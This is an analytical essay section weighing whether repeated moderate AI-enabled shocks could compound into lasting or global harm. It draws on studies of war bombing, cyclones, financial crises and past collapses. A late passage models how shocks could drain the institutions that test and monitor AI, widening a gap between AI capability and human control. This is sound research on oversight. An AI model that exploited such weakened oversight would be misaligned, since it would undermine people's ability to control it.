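To show that recovery slows with each shock, researchers would need a place that suffered several shocks of similar size. They would measure the same service every week and check whether it took longer each time to return to, say, 90 per cent of normal. They would also need similar places that had suffered only one shock, to check whether recovery was slowing everywhere for another reason, such as a national shortage of builders.

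Neither Machlis and colleagues nor Buijs and colleagues offer such a measurement. *Resilience for Compounding and Cascading Events* (2022), by a National Academies committee, lists long-term observation of places hit by successive disasters as a research need. Two years later, according to the National Academies summary, the Gulf Coast study still called research on the topic "nascent" and warned that its conclusions might not apply elsewhere. Satellite images of night-time lights could help, since they show how quickly electricity returns after each event.

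The best numbers so far measure how much one disaster worsens the damage from the next, not how it affects the speed of repair. In 2017, flash floods in Nepal struck buildings that the Gorkha earthquake had weakened two years earlier. According to research cited by Buijs and colleagues, the earlier damage made the flood damage up to 300 per cent worse in some cases.

Larger shocks can have much the same result as slower repair. When the model hospital repaired half of its deficit between yearly 10-point shocks, its peak deficit settled at 20 points. If each shock also adds half a point for every point still unrepaired, the peak settles at 40. If it adds a full point, the peak rises by 10 points every year and never settles, even though the hospital still repairs half of its deficit between shocks. Real hospitals may well face larger shocks after an attack, because computer systems that technicians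 have rebuilt in a hurry may be easier to break into.

The answer also depends on what researchers count as recovery. Electricity returned to Lake Charles in weeks, but the only hospital in neighbouring Cameron Parish was still closed in November 2023. The Current's *Soaring insurance costs threaten Louisiana's disaster resilience* reports that four years after the storms, much of the city had its homes, businesses and infrastructure back, but the mayor's biggest concern was the lack of affordable property insurance. The city had largely recovered if recovery means repairing buildings, but not if it means being able to pay for the next hurricane.

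## Evidence on full recovery and lasting damage

Economists have followed cities and countries for decades after wars, storms and financial crises, long enough to test premise 5, that some damage lasts after the shocks stop. Their results conflict. In some studies, even very heavy destruction had no measurable effect after twenty years. In others, people were still poorer, or dying earlier, long after fairly ordinary storms.

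### What counts as recovery

Suppose a country's income per person is 100 and grows by 2 per cent a year. After twenty years it will be 149. If a disaster strikes at the start and income reaches only 138 by then, people are much richer than before the disaster but about 7 per cent poorer than they would have been without it.

*The Causal Effect of Environmental Catastrophe on Long-Run Economic Growth* (Hsiang and Jina, 2014) groups theories about disasters by what they predict for a country's long-run income. Under "creative destruction", rebuilding and new ideas speed up growth and lift income above its pre-disaster trend. Under "build back better", income first falls below that trend and then overtakes it, because the replacement buildings and machines are better. Under "recovery to trend", income falls and then catches up to the trend. Under "no recovery", income keeps growing but stays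 below the trend.

Only the last of these is lasting damage. It is much milder than civilisational dysfunction, in which people lose services they used to have, because a country that ends at 138 can afford more nurses than it could at 100.

### Studies that find full recovery

American bombers targeted 66 Japanese cities in the Second World War and destroyed about half of the built-up area in the typical one. *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points* (Davis and Weinstein, 2002) compared how 303 cities grew after the war with how much they had shrunk between 1940 and 1947, using deaths and destroyed buildings to isolate the effect of the bombing. By 1960 the typical city had regained its prewar share of the population. Adjusted for prewar growth, the recovery was about three quarters complete by 1960 and fully complete by 1965. Government rebuilding money made little difference.

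Even Hiroshima, where the atomic bomb immediately killed about a fifth of the population, returned to its earlier path. Takeda and Yamagishi (2024), in *The economic dynamics of city structure*, found that the city's internal layout recovered within five years. Their model also allows an outcome in which the centre never recovers, so the recovery may have depended partly on people expecting it.

A city's share of the population doesn't show whether its people were healthy or well off. If the bombing had made all of Japan poorer, the shares could have stayed the same. Deaths averaged only about 1 per cent of the population in the cities that had any, so most of the missing residents were refugees with a reason to return. And about 80 per cent of the cities, with 37 per cent of the urban population, had escaped almost unharmed, so the bombed cities could draw people and goods from them.

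Vietnam was far poorer than Japan and suffered far heavier bombing. Miguel and Roland's *The long-run impact of bombing Vietnam* (2011) compared 584 districts about 25 years after the war. Bombing was heaviest near the 17th parallel, a border foreign governments had chosen in 1954, so the study used distance from that line to separate the effect of the bombs from other differences between districts. It estimated that an average amount of bombing raised a district's poverty rate by 0.8 percentage points, with a plausible range from 1.9 points lower to 3.5 points higher, when the average poverty rate was 41 per cent. Heavily bombed provinces seem to have been somewhat poorer in the early 1990s, but their consumption then grew faster, probably helped by extra state investment.

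In their 2023 *Corrigendum to "The long-run impact of bombing Vietnam"*, Miguel and Roland reported that they had placed the districts about two degrees of latitude too far north. Correcting the error left their main findings largely unchanged.

Miguel and Roland compare districts with each other, so their method can't detect a loss that all of Vietnam shared. In 2005 income per person was about $3,300 in Vietnam, $8,700 in Thailand and $16,500 in Malaysia. The war may explain some of that gap, but so may decades of central planning. In Quang Tri province, only 11 of 3,500 villages escaped bombing, and poverty was still high in 1999. This hints at a threshold of bombing above which the damage lasts, though Miguel and Roland call the idea speculative.

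The best-known finding of recovery for whole countries comes from Cavallo, Galiani and colleagues (2013), in *Catastrophic Natural Disasters and Economic Growth*. They compared each stricken country with a "synthetic control", a weighted mix of unaffected countries whose income had followed the same path before the disaster. In the 2010 working-paper version, they reported that ten years after disasters that killed more than 233 people per million, income per person had fallen by 10 per cent. Without the disaster, it would have risen by about 18 per cent.

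But only four such disasters had usable data, and revolutions had followed two of them, in Iran and Nicaragua. The other two showed no significant loss. Neither did larger groups of 18 disasters that killed more than 17 people per million and 22 that killed more than 7. In Britain those rates would mean about 1,200 and 500 deaths, so the last group takes in the deadliest moderate shocks along with much bigger ones. (Deaths are a poor guide to the size of a cyberattack, which may cost billions and kill almost nobody.)

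Setting the revolutions aside may also leave out part of the damage. Some have argued that the 1972 earthquake in Managua helped bring down Nicaragua's ruler, Anastasio Somoza, who siphoned off relief money. Cavallo and colleagues couldn't establish that link. If the link is real, political upheaval is one way a disaster does lasting harm. For countries with several large disasters, Cavallo and colleagues used only the years up to the second one, so their result can't show the effect of repeated disasters.

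### Studies that find lasting damage

Hsiang and Jina reconstructed the winds that every country experienced in some 6,700 cyclones between 1950 and 2008, then compared each country's growth after a storm with its own growth at other times. Because the path and timing of storms are largely random, the difference should be due to the storms. A year of cyclone exposure one standard deviation above normal left income per person 3.6 per cent lower twenty years later. For a year in the top tenth, the loss was 7.4 per cent, as in the example above. Growth was slightly slower for fifteen years and never rebounded, in rich countries as well as poor ones.

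These losses add up when storms recur. A country with a one-standard-deviation storm year every seven years would lose about half a percentage point of growth a year, and after half a century would be about 23 per cent poorer than without the storms. This is hysteresis without a threshold, because the damage from each storm is permanent but does not make the next storm more harmful.

The slowdown is so slight that even small errors are a serious concern. A loss of 7.4 per cent over fifteen years is about half a percentage point of growth a year. If the model misjudged a country's underlying growth by a tenth of a point a year, the estimate after twenty years would be off by about 2 points. When Hsiang and Jina simulated a world without cyclones, storms accounted for a gap of 6.2 percentage points between the annual growth rates of China and the Philippines. The real gap was 5.6 points, so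 economic policy and politics would explain none of it. Hsiang and Jina advise caution about these simulations, but the result is also a reason to suspect that their basic estimate is too high.

Financial crises can have lasting effects even though they destroy no buildings. Valerie Cerra and Sweta Saxena (2008) studied 190 countries and found little or no rebound after banking and currency crises. In Hsiang and Jina's comparison, based on Cerra and Saxena's results, income after ten years was 7.5 per cent lower following a banking crisis, 4 per cent lower following a currency crisis or a weakening of the limits on a government's power, and 3 per cent lower following a civil war. Coen Teulings and Nikolay Zubanov later re-estimated the effect of banking crises with a method less sensitive to the choice of model and found a loss of about 10 per cent, with little sign of recovery.

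However, banking crises often follow booms. If the boom could not have lasted, a comparison with the boom's growth rate exaggerates the damage the crisis did. Economic trouble can cause a banking crisis as well as result from one.

Rachel Young and Solomon Hsiang (2024) examined 501 tropical cyclones that struck the United States between 1930 and 2015 and found that death rates in the affected states stayed higher for about fifteen years. They estimated that the average storm led to 7,000 to 11,000 extra deaths, while official counts averaged 24 per storm. Lost savings, weaker public budgets and stress are possible causes, but Young and Hsiang couldn't determine which of these mattered.

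Spread over fifteen years, the estimate is roughly 500 to 700 deaths per storm each year, in a country where two to three million people now die annually. Like the income study's result, it depends on adding up many small delayed effects. Hsiang worked on both studies, so they are less independent than findings from separate teams would be.

### Why the results differ

| Study | Comparison | Outcome | Remaining loss |
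|---|---|---|---|
| Davis and Weinstein | Bombed and unbombed Japanese cities | Share of population | None after 15 to 20 years |
| Miguel and Roland | Vietnamese districts | Poverty, consumption, literacy | None detected after about 25 years |
| Cavallo and colleagues | Stricken countries and similar ones | Income per person | None detected unless revolution followed |
| Hsiang and Jina | The same country at different times | Income per person | 3.6 to 7.4% after 20 years for the storms described |
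| Cerra and Saxena | Countries with and without crises | National output | 4 to 7.5% after 10 years for financial crises |
| Young and Hsiang | US states before and after storms | Deaths | Higher death rates for about 15 years |

Some of these results are compatible. A loss of 3 or 4 per cent would probably be too small to detect among 22 disasters in very different countries, so Cavallo and colleagues could have missed losses as large as those Hsiang and Jina found in ordinary storm years.

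Findings about recovery also depend on whether researchers follow places or people. New Orleans had about 485,000 residents in 2000 and 384,000 in 2020, so by Davis and Weinstein's measure, it has not recovered from Hurricane Katrina. But Tatyana Deryugina and colleagues used tax returns to follow the people who had lived there, and found that within a few years their incomes had overtaken those of similar people elsewhere. Deryugina and David Molitor found that elderly and disabled residents were about 2 percentage points more likely to be alive eight years later, mainly because many had moved to places with lower death rates. Many former residents could do well because most of the country was undamaged, which might not be true in a long run of nationwide shocks.

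Averages can hide lasting losses. *The Long-Term Impacts of Bombing Vietnam on Occupations Over Cohorts* (Le Thy Ha, 2026) studies villages in southern Vietnam instead of districts. During the war, the American military rounded its security scores for villages, and villages with scores just below a cut-off suffered more bombing than nearly identical ones just above it. In 2018, an average amount of wartime bombing still raised the share of people in low-skilled work by about 10 percentage points and cut income by more than half, even among people born after the war.

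That loss is surprisingly large, since Ha found no lasting effect on education or population. The most successful villagers may have moved away, in which case a survey of those who stayed would overstate the loss. Villages that lost half their income would also probably have lowered the average for their districts, unless their neighbours gained. Still, a study of districts could easily miss a smaller loss in a few villages in each.

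In Cambodia, the lasting effect of American bombing depended on how many bombs were left unexploded, and bombs were less likely to explode on soft ground. *The aerial bombing of Cambodia and the recovery of communities* (Lenhart, Norris and Ta, 2026) compares places just inside and just outside bombed areas, separately for soft and hard soil. More than thirty years later, bombed communities on soft soil had worse health, lower incomes and less developed villages than their unbombed neighbours. On hard soil, where most bombs had exploded, bombed communities were doing better than their neighbours, perhaps because they had rebuilt with newer technology.

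Unexploded bombs keep farmers from ploughing deeply, clearing new land or borrowing to invest. In the growth model that Lenhart and colleagues use, lower output also means less saving, so the loss grows over time:

long-run output = (1 − drag)^1.5 × output without the hazard

A hazard that cuts productivity by 10 per cent therefore eventually lowers output by about 15 per cent. The closest equivalent after a cyberattack would be hidden access that the intruders keep after technicians have restored the computers. If a hospital can't be sure that its network is clean, it may keep using slow manual checks or put off connecting new equipment. Finding hidden access is separate work from restoring service, and an organisation facing its third attack of the year may skip the search.

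Finally, recovery depends on whether institutions still work. Guglielmo Barone and Sauro Mocetti compared two Italian regions that suffered large earthquakes. Twenty years later, income per person in Friuli, struck in 1976, was 23 per cent higher than it would have been without the earthquake. In Irpinia, struck in 1980, it was 12 per cent lower. Both regions received a lot of aid, but in Irpinia it seems to have increased corruption. Best and Burke (2017) note in their study of Haiti that the Italian evidence shows bad outcomes are more likely where institutions were weaker beforehand. Similarly, Broadstreet's *Legacies of Wartime Destruction* reports that bombed cities in West Germany recovered much as Japan's had, while those in East Germany did not follow the same pattern.

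Bombing sometimes leaves less lasting damage than a banking crisis, perhaps because of what each destroys. Japan's bombed cities lost buildings but kept people who knew how to run them, while a banking crisis damages the system for deciding who can borrow. Most AI-enabled shocks, like banking crises, would leave buildings standing, so whether their effects lasted would depend more on what happened to credit, staff and trust than on the cost of repairs.

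The studies finding recovery are probably somewhat biased towards states that survived, because researchers need decades of records and a state that falls apart stops keeping them. Cavallo and colleagues found ten disasters above their highest cut-off but excluded six that lacked data or a good comparison. We can't tell which way those six would have moved the result.

A single moderate shock to a rich, well-run state therefore probably does little lasting damage, perhaps a few per cent of income at most. The evidence for larger losses comes mainly from financial crises, political upheaval and places where the hazard persisted.

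### Are shocks coinciding more often?

Louis Delannoy and colleagues (2025) studied shocks to countries between 1970 and 2019, including extreme weather, conflicts and economic crises. They found that shocks had become more common and coincided more often.

Part of such a rise may come from better records. Cavallo and colleagues concluded that the growing number of disasters in EM-DAT, the most widely used disaster database, mostly reflected better recording of mild events. Large disasters showed no trend between 1970 and 2008. An event can enter the database with as few as ten deaths, and about a third of all country-years contain at least one event. The problem is probably smaller for economic crises and wars, which are harder to overlook.

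If shocks coincide more often, that also doesn't show that one is causing another. Two independent shocks that each have a 10 per cent chance in a given year coincide in 1 per cent of years, and if both chances double, they coincide in 4 per cent. So even if AI only doubled the number of independent shocks, it could quadruple the number that coincide. Facing two shocks at once is no easier for a hospital when they are unrelated.

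Climate change may shorten the gaps further. Buijs and colleagues cite a projection that the interval between consecutive cyclones on the US coast, now 10 to 92 years depending on the place, will fall to one to three years by the end of the century. If growth does stay lower for fifteen years after a storm, the effects of several storms would overlap.

### When a shock helps people prepare

Heidi Kreibich and colleagues (2022) compared 45 pairs of floods or droughts that struck the same area, on average 16 years apart. When the second event was no more severe than the first, it usually did less damage, which suggests that people had learned from the first. When it was more severe, it did more damage in all but two cases, floods in Barcelona and on the Danube, where the authorities had invested heavily in defences, warnings and coordination after the first event. But a milder flood would have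 done less damage anyway, so the pairs are less clear evidence of the benefit of learning than an experiment would be.

According to Buijs and colleagues, Stefan Hochrainer-Stigler and colleagues (2025) concluded that moderate, manageable floods can encourage learning, while extreme or constant flooding stalls it. A very large shock uses up the money, staff and attention needed to adapt, and a run of smaller ones can do the same. In simulations that Buijs and colleagues cite, middle-income households that would quickly recover from one disaster risked falling into poverty after several.

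The cyclone study also contains evidence of adaptation. Countries with more experience of cyclones still suffered losses, but they lost less from a storm of a given strength, probably because they had paid for better protection.

A simple sum shows how much difference learning could make. Suppose the first shock leaves a lasting loss of 1 point of function, and each later shock of the same kind leaves 20 per cent less than the one before. The total can never exceed

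total lasting loss = first loss / share learned = 1 / 0.2 = 5 points

however many shocks follow. If people learn only 5 per cent each time, the limit is 20 points. It is also 20 points if they learn 20 per cent each time but face four kinds of shock, and what they learn from one is no use against the others. A society facing a mixture of cyberattacks, outbreaks and forged warnings may therefore learn more slowly than one that faces only floods.

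The evidence doesn't show exactly how far apart shocks must be to strengthen a society rather than weaken it. Most of the pairs of events in Kreibich's study were many years apart. The health systems that learned most clearly from an outbreak, in Guinea and South Korea, also had about five years before the next large test. Moderate shocks are most likely to strengthen a society if they resemble each other, don't grow much larger and leave years for rebuilding. When shocks are months apart, societies usually have to postpone improvements.

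AI could change this in both directions. Attackers can switch methods once a defence works, so lessons from earlier attacks may not apply. But a software fix can reach every hospital in a country within days, while flood walls have to be built separately for each river.

### The case nobody has studied

No study covers a series of different, deliberate shocks to a rich state. The bombing campaigns were deliberate, but they used one kind of weapon and ended. Cyclones recur, but nobody aims them at a country that is still recovering. Most of the financial crises in Cerra and Saxena's data were not deliberate.

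The closest case may be the Basque Country, one of Spain's richest regions. The separatist group ETA killed more than 800 people over about four decades, many of them elsewhere in Spain, and extorted money from businesses. Alberto Abadie and Javier Gardeazabal (2003) compared the region with a weighted average of other Spanish regions and estimated that terrorism had lowered its income per person by about 10 per cent. The attacks were small compared with most shocks considered here, but investors had no reason to think they would stop.

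Abadie and Gardeazabal also studied a truce in 1998 and 1999. Shares in companies with much of their business in the region did better than other Spanish shares when the truce seemed credible, and worse when it collapsed. At least part of the cost therefore came from the expectation of further attacks, and investors thought peace could undo it. The region was part of a functioning national state throughout, so its experience can't show how a whole country would fare.

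## Whether lasting damage could become worldwide and irreversible

Most of the recoveries described so far depended on places the damage hadn't reached. Japan's bombed cities drew people and goods from undamaged ones, and Spain restarted its grid with help from France and Morocco. Premise 6 is that lasting damage could build up in so many societies at once that no such places would be left.

The damage would also have to be permanent to be existential. Sienicki and Sienicki call a collapse irreversible only if people permanently lose the capacity to preserve or restore a viable future for civilisation. That future needn't include today's institutions or technologies, so losing a particular government or industry isn't enough.

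### What worldwide damage would require

Four things would probably have to happen together:

- Many countries are badly impaired at the same time.
- Too few healthy countries remain to help them.
- People lose the means of repair, such as skills, spare parts, records and governments that others will obey.
- Shocks keep coming while societies are weak.

Moderate shocks that hit countries independently are very unlikely to impair many of them at once. Suppose each of the 20 largest economies is badly impaired 10 per cent of the time, independently of the others. The chance that at least ten are impaired at once is then about 1 in 140,000. If each is impaired 30 per cent of the time, the chance rises to about 1 in 20. Moderate shocks could impair many countries at once this way only if they had already made serious impairment common in large, rich countries, and no recorded cyberattacks or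 outbreaks have come close to doing that.

A shared weakness could impair many countries much sooner. The CrowdStrike failure reached much of the world within hours, but nearly all the affected computers were working again after about ten days. A single event would have to be far bigger than a moderate shock to disable half of the large economies for years. A nuclear war or a pandemic much worse than COVID-19 might do that.

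The supply of helpers matters because damage can rise steeply as it shrinks. Suppose that impaired countries recover only with outside help, and that the help each one gets is proportional to the share of countries still healthy. Let x be the share of countries that are impaired, a the yearly rate at which healthy countries become impaired, and b the yearly rate at which an impaired country recovers when nearly all the others are healthy. Then

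dx/dt = a(1 − x) − bx(1 − x)

The impaired share settles at a/b, or at 100 per cent if a is at least as large as b. In the table, recovery takes five years on average when help is plentiful. For comparison, the middle column shows countries that recover in five years without help.

| Average time before a healthy country is badly impaired | Share impaired if countries recover alone | Share impaired if they need help |
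|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 20% | 25% |
| 10 years | 33% | 50% |
| 5 years | 50% | 100% |

In the model, if the shocks stop while any country is still healthy, all the others eventually recover. If only 1 per cent of countries were healthy at that point, half would be healthy after 23 years. Damage is therefore permanent and worldwide only if no healthy country is left to help the others or the shocks never stop. Real countries can also do much of the repair themselves, so total failure is less likely than in the table's last column.

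But healthy countries don't always help a failed one recover quickly. Somalia had no effective national government for about two decades after 1991, although most of the world was healthy and foreign troops intervened several times. Civil war caused that breakdown, so the case isn't evidence about moderate shocks, but it shows that one modern society can stay dysfunctional for a generation.

Some means of repair are easier to lose than others, and skills can disappear if few people have them. When the palaces of Bronze Age Greece fell around 1200 BCE, Greeks stopped writing for roughly four centuries, probably because only palace scribes had known how. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, warns that AI can displace local knowledge that communities rely on for resilience. Engineers could similarly forget how to run a water plant by hand. But textbooks are widely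 available and billions of people can read them, so most technical skills would be slow to relearn only if a whole generation had stopped using them.

A single cyberattack can threaten a whole company's records. The NotPetya malware wiped nearly every copy of the directory that controlled access to Maersk's network. The company rebuilt it from a single copy in Ghana, which had survived because a power cut had taken it offline. But to destroy the land registers and bank ledgers of most countries, attackers would have to find thousands of separate backups, many of them offline.

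A few factories make most of the world's large transformers and advanced chips. When cyberattacks have stopped factories, the stoppages have usually lasted weeks, and destroying enough of these plants to prevent repair worldwide would be a very large shock. Authority seems the most likely of the four to erode through moderate shocks, since badly handled emergencies can lower trust for decades. But Americans have mostly kept paying their taxes while distrusting their federal government for most of the past fifty years.

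AI-enabled attacks, unlike storms, are also limited by the damage they do. Criminals need victims who can pay, and AI models need electricity, chips and working networks. Shocks that disabled most societies would disable many of the attackers too. A government in a healthy country could keep attacking the others, but then at least one society would have escaped the damage. Engineered pathogens are the main exception, because they spread without further effort from the people who released them. An outbreak that kept spreading through a weakened world would soon be too large to count as moderate.

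### Past collapses and the reply from interconnection

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity going extinct or failing to recover. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected than any past civilisation, so trouble in one region can quickly become global, as COVID-19 did.

Fast spread doesn't make damage permanent, however. World output fell by about 3 per cent in 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, and passed its earlier level the following year. The connections that spread the virus also carried its genetic sequence, vaccines and emergency loans. In the model above, doubling both the rate of damage and the rate of help leaves the share of impaired countries unchanged.

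Help may arrive later than harm. By the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose of a COVID-19 vaccine, largely because rich countries had bought most of the early supply. Kasirzadeh's reply would be stronger with evidence that connections spread damage faster than they bring help, or that modern societies have lost ways of recovering that older ones had.

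Luke Kemp, a Cambridge researcher who has compared hundreds of collapses, makes the second of those arguments in *Goliath's Curse* (2025). He defines societal collapse as a fairly rapid and lasting breakdown of government, economy and population together. Most past states ended without collapsing in this sense.

Two of Kemp's cases ended very differently. As the western Roman Empire broke up, the city of Rome shrank from about 1 million people to 30,000, but people never entirely abandoned it, and the eastern half of the empire lasted about another thousand years. Cahokia, a city of 10,000 to 15,000 people near present-day St Louis, lost half its population within fifty years of the first signs of trouble. A little over a century later, people had left the city and much of the surrounding region. Nobody rebuilt the city, but much of its culture survived in other Native American communities.

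The nearest precedent for premise 6 is the end of the Late Bronze Age. A network of states that included Egypt, Mycenaean Greece, Assyria and Babylonia collapsed in less than a century, starting around 1200 BCE. But Egypt and Assyria survived in weaker form, Assyria later built a larger empire than before, and societies outside the network carried on.

Carrington (2025), in *'Self-termination is most likely'*, reports Kemp's three reasons for expecting a global collapse to be worse than earlier ones. First, rulers fighting to keep power now have nuclear weapons. Second, people can no longer go back to farming or foraging. Third, the threats are larger. The world is heading for 3°C of warming, whereas past climate shifts usually involved about 1°C in one region.

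Nuclear war and 3°C of warming aren't moderate shocks, so only the loss of farming as a fallback supports the claim that moderate shocks could do irreversible damage. Kemp says that people became taller and healthier after Rome fell, partly because they had escaped its taxes and returned to the land. Only about 1 per cent of British workers farm today, and most of them depend on fuel, machinery and fertiliser that others supply. A modern city therefore has less time to restore its services before people go hungry. That makes a long interruption deadlier, but the survivors might still restore the services eventually.

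In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that humanity would probably recover even from a catastrophe that killed 99 per cent of people, because survivors would still have books, tools and highly productive crops. A shortage of easily mined coal might make it harder to industrialise again. Resources also mattered in *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026), a mathematical model of civilisations that collapse and recover. The speed at which a civilisation used up its resources had a large effect on the results, while the share of technology that survived a collapse had almost none. Recovery is built into the model, so it can't be used to estimate how likely recovery is.

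Both works concern damage much worse than institutional dysfunction. Dysfunction leaves most people, buildings and libraries intact, so repair should be easier, unless the surviving institutions themselves prevent it.

### Whether repeated shocks strengthened past societies

Archaeologists have tested whether populations that suffered more setbacks coped better with later ones. Riris, Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations*, studied 16 regions over 30,000 years. They used the number of radiocarbon-dated remains as a rough index of population and looked for periods when the index fell significantly below its expected growth path. They found 154 such downturns, with a median length of 98 years. The index fell by more than half in about a third of them. In about 40 per cent of cases, it had returned to at least 90 per cent of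 its starting level by the end of the downturn.

Of the factors Riris and colleagues tested, the frequency of downturns best predicted both how little activity fell and how well it recovered, accounting for 46 per cent of the variation in the first and 29 per cent in the second. Farmers and herders had more downturns than most other groups. The researchers suggest this made them more vulnerable but also better at recovering, and speculate that hard times spread useful knowledge and strengthened ties between communities.

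The way the study measures frequency may have produced part of this result. As the study describes it, each downturn's score is its place in the region's sequence of downturns divided by how long it lasted. A region's fourth downturn would score 80 per thousand years if it lasted 50 years, but 20 if it lasted 200. Short downturns therefore count as more frequent, and they are likely to be shallow anyway because the population had less time to fall. Later downturns also score higher, so some of the apparent benefit of frequency could come from other improvements over time.

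The sample also leaves out regions with no recorded downturns, and the dates can't show who recovered. If newcomers resettled an empty valley, activity there would rise again even though the original community was gone.

Evidence from the American Southwest supports the opposite conclusion. *Loss of resilience preceded transformations of pre-Hispanic Pueblo societies* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2021) used tree rings to count the trees people felled for building each year between AD 500 and 1300. Building boomed and then slumped five times, as people left their villages and changed their architecture and pottery.

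They looked for critical slowing down (slower recovery near a threshold), which makes each year's figure more like the last. This pattern appeared before four of the five slumps, and the estimated probability of such a pattern arising by chance was 0.4 per cent. Poor maize harvests alone don't explain the slumps, because equally bad harvests at other times were not followed by one. This is some of the best historical support for premise 4 and for Kasirzadeh's idea that a modest disturbance can tip a weakened society.

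However, Scheffer and colleagues studied only periods already known to have ended in a slump, so we can't tell how often the same warning appears before nothing happens. They suspect that crowding, inequality and violence weakened these societies, which is different from a run of outside shocks. No such warning appeared before the final and most dramatic change, when the remaining farmers left the Four Corners region in the late 1200s, though the record for that period is short enough that noise could have hidden one. Their departure coincided with a severe climatic downturn. The farmers also had somewhere to go, and moved south and south-east.

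The two studies could both be right because they cover different timescales. A population may learn from setbacks over thousands of years while a particular way of life becomes fragile within two centuries. Ecologists have found a similar contrast in forests. *Recovery and resilience of tropical forests after disturbance* (Cole, Bhagwat and Willis, 2014) found that forests with a longer history of frequent disturbance regrew faster, while studies of recent, rapid human damage found that recovery slowed as disturbance increased. AI-enabled shocks would be new, often deliberate and perhaps only months apart, so the studies of recent damage are probably the better guide.

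States also seem to become more fragile with age. *The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2023) found that a premodern state's risk of ending rose steeply for about two centuries and then levelled off. Its main database covered 324 states up to 1800, and according to the website Resilience, a second database of 291 polities gave similar results. An earlier study of 42 empires found that the risk didn't change with age.

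These endings were often much milder than collapses. *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp, 2024) counts Rome's change from republic to empire as an ending, along with coups that replaced one Chinese dynasty with another. Very short-lived states may also have left too few records to enter the database, which would make young states look safer than they were. A risk that rises with a state's age fits the idea that weaknesses accumulate, but it can't show that shocks caused those weaknesses or that the damage was lasting.

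Small farming societies are useful mainly as evidence about general mechanisms, such as slowing recovery or people's reluctance to abandon a failing way of life. They are a poor guide to whether a modern society would recover, or how long it would take. Their people grew their own food and could often walk to new land, but had no vaccines, written manuals or distant governments to send aid. Even a recovery that archaeologists would call normal could take a century, longer than anyone affected would live.

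The causes of ancient downturns are also often uncertain. Riris and colleagues found no clear cause for 65 of their 154 downturns. Plunkett and Swindles (2022) warn in *Bucking the trend* against blaming climate for social change just because the dates match. They found that people kept using a remote upland site in the north of Ireland through the climate swings of the last thousand years.

### Catastrophe by accumulation, greater vulnerability or adaptation

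Kasirzadeh holds that accumulated damage could lead to an existential catastrophe. Part of the disagreement is about definitions, since the philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as a single decisive event, which excludes gradual decline. Kasirzadeh also mentions a weaker claim, that accumulated damage could be catastrophic without being existential. The historical evidence fits this claim much better, because it includes long and widespread breakdowns but no permanent worldwide one.

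A more cautious position is that moderate shocks make some other catastrophe more likely. Bales takes roughly this view, as do Liu and colleagues. This position doesn't need premise 6, because it would be enough for a few important countries to be weak for a few years if the larger danger arrived during that time.

Others expect people to adapt before the damage becomes permanent. Jedlička's point about political resistance and the finding that practice helped past populations recover both support this view. But adaptation can require the end of existing institutions. One of the researchers behind the 2023 study of states told the University of Exeter that some past societies had survived crises, "but they had to reinvent themselves in the process".

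Most countries seem most likely to adapt if they face only moderate shocks. To cause lasting damage worldwide, the shocks would have to overcome local repair, outside help and learning everywhere at once. The risk that they could leave countries more vulnerable to a larger danger is harder to dismiss, especially if that danger also comes from AI.

### When weakened institutions have to govern AI

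Shocks could make AI itself harder to control. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a gap between what AI systems can do and people's capacity to understand, monitor and stop them:

gap = AI capability − capacity for control

They admit that neither quantity has an agreed scale, and that a widening gap doesn't prove control is inadequate. But they note that the same institutions may be responsible for both prevention and recovery. If a government moves its few security specialists from testing AI models to restoring hospital networks, the gap widens even if the models haven't changed. Weaker testing may then allow more attacks, which would take up more of the specialists' time.

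The simpler hospital model, with constant recovery, gives an idea of how strong this feedback would have to be. One 10-point shock a year leaves an average deficit of about 14 points. Let s be the number of shocks a year without any feedback, d the size of each shock, r the recovery rate and m the number of extra shocks a year for every point of deficit in the institutions that oversee AI. Then

shocks per year = s / (1 − md/r)

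If every 10 points of deficit allow an extra 0.2 shocks a year, a rate of one shock a year rises to 1.4 and levels off. If they allow an extra 0.5, it levels off at 3.6. At 0.7 or more, the rate keeps growing, even though recovery never weakens. This growth would be another way for premise 1 to come true, even if attackers' tools stopped improving.

Nobody has measured m, and it could be negative, because disasters also prompt governments to act. In 1962, after the drug thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly outside the United States, Congress required companies to prove their drugs worked. If governments prevented 0.5 shocks a year for every 10 points of deficit, the rate would fall from one shock a year to about 0.6.

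In the thalidomide case, the injuries were visible and the product could be identified. After a cyberattack, investigators may never learn whether AI was involved, so voters may demand better hospital computers but not tighter rules on AI. Governments may also respond to repeated emergencies by giving themselves or a few companies more power, which is one of the dangers Bales describes.

The feedback could start long before most countries were impaired. Companies in the United States and China build most of the world's leading models, so a few bad years there could weaken oversight of systems people use everywhere. But the agencies that test AI are small compared with a health service, so a government could keep them fully staffed at little cost through a long run of emergencies.

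## Measuring resilience and breaking the sequence

Nobody has measured most of the quantities that determine whether shocks compound, such as how much recovery slows or where a threshold lies. Kasirzadeh considers the related objection that the accumulative hypothesis is of little use because tracking the combined effect of many small disruptions may be impossible. Kasirzadeh replies that the model's complexity is "a key advantage", since understanding how disruptions interact helps us decide what to monitor. Separate bodies could each watch one sector and share their data, as financial regulators do to find risks to the whole banking system. Kasirzadeh admits that someone still has to develop this monitoring.

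The reply gives a good reason to want monitoring but little reason to think it would work. Financial regulators had far better data on banks than anyone has on the resilience of hospitals or water companies, and most still failed to foresee the 2008 crisis.

### Scoring a country before a shock

The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* is one of the few existing tools built for AI risks. Besides coping and adaptive capacity, it covers vulnerability, meaning the conditions that make a society easier to harm. Its designers tried it on Australia, using public data. These are some of their entries for cyberattacks:

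| Group | Indicator | Australia |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Businesses with ten or more staff that suffered cyber incidents | 30.5% (OECD average 19.5%) |
| Coping | Software developers on the website GitHub, as a proxy for security staff | 1.8 million (19th in the world) |
| Adaptive | Government bodies that met required security practices in 2024 | 15% |

It is hard to draw a conclusion from these figures. Most software developers aren't security specialists, and one international index puts Australia in its top tier for cybersecurity despite the 15 per cent. The designers didn't calculate an overall score, and without a baseline they couldn't tell whether Australia was resilient enough. They did find specific weaknesses, including medical stockpiles and the lack of compulsory screening for synthetic DNA orders.

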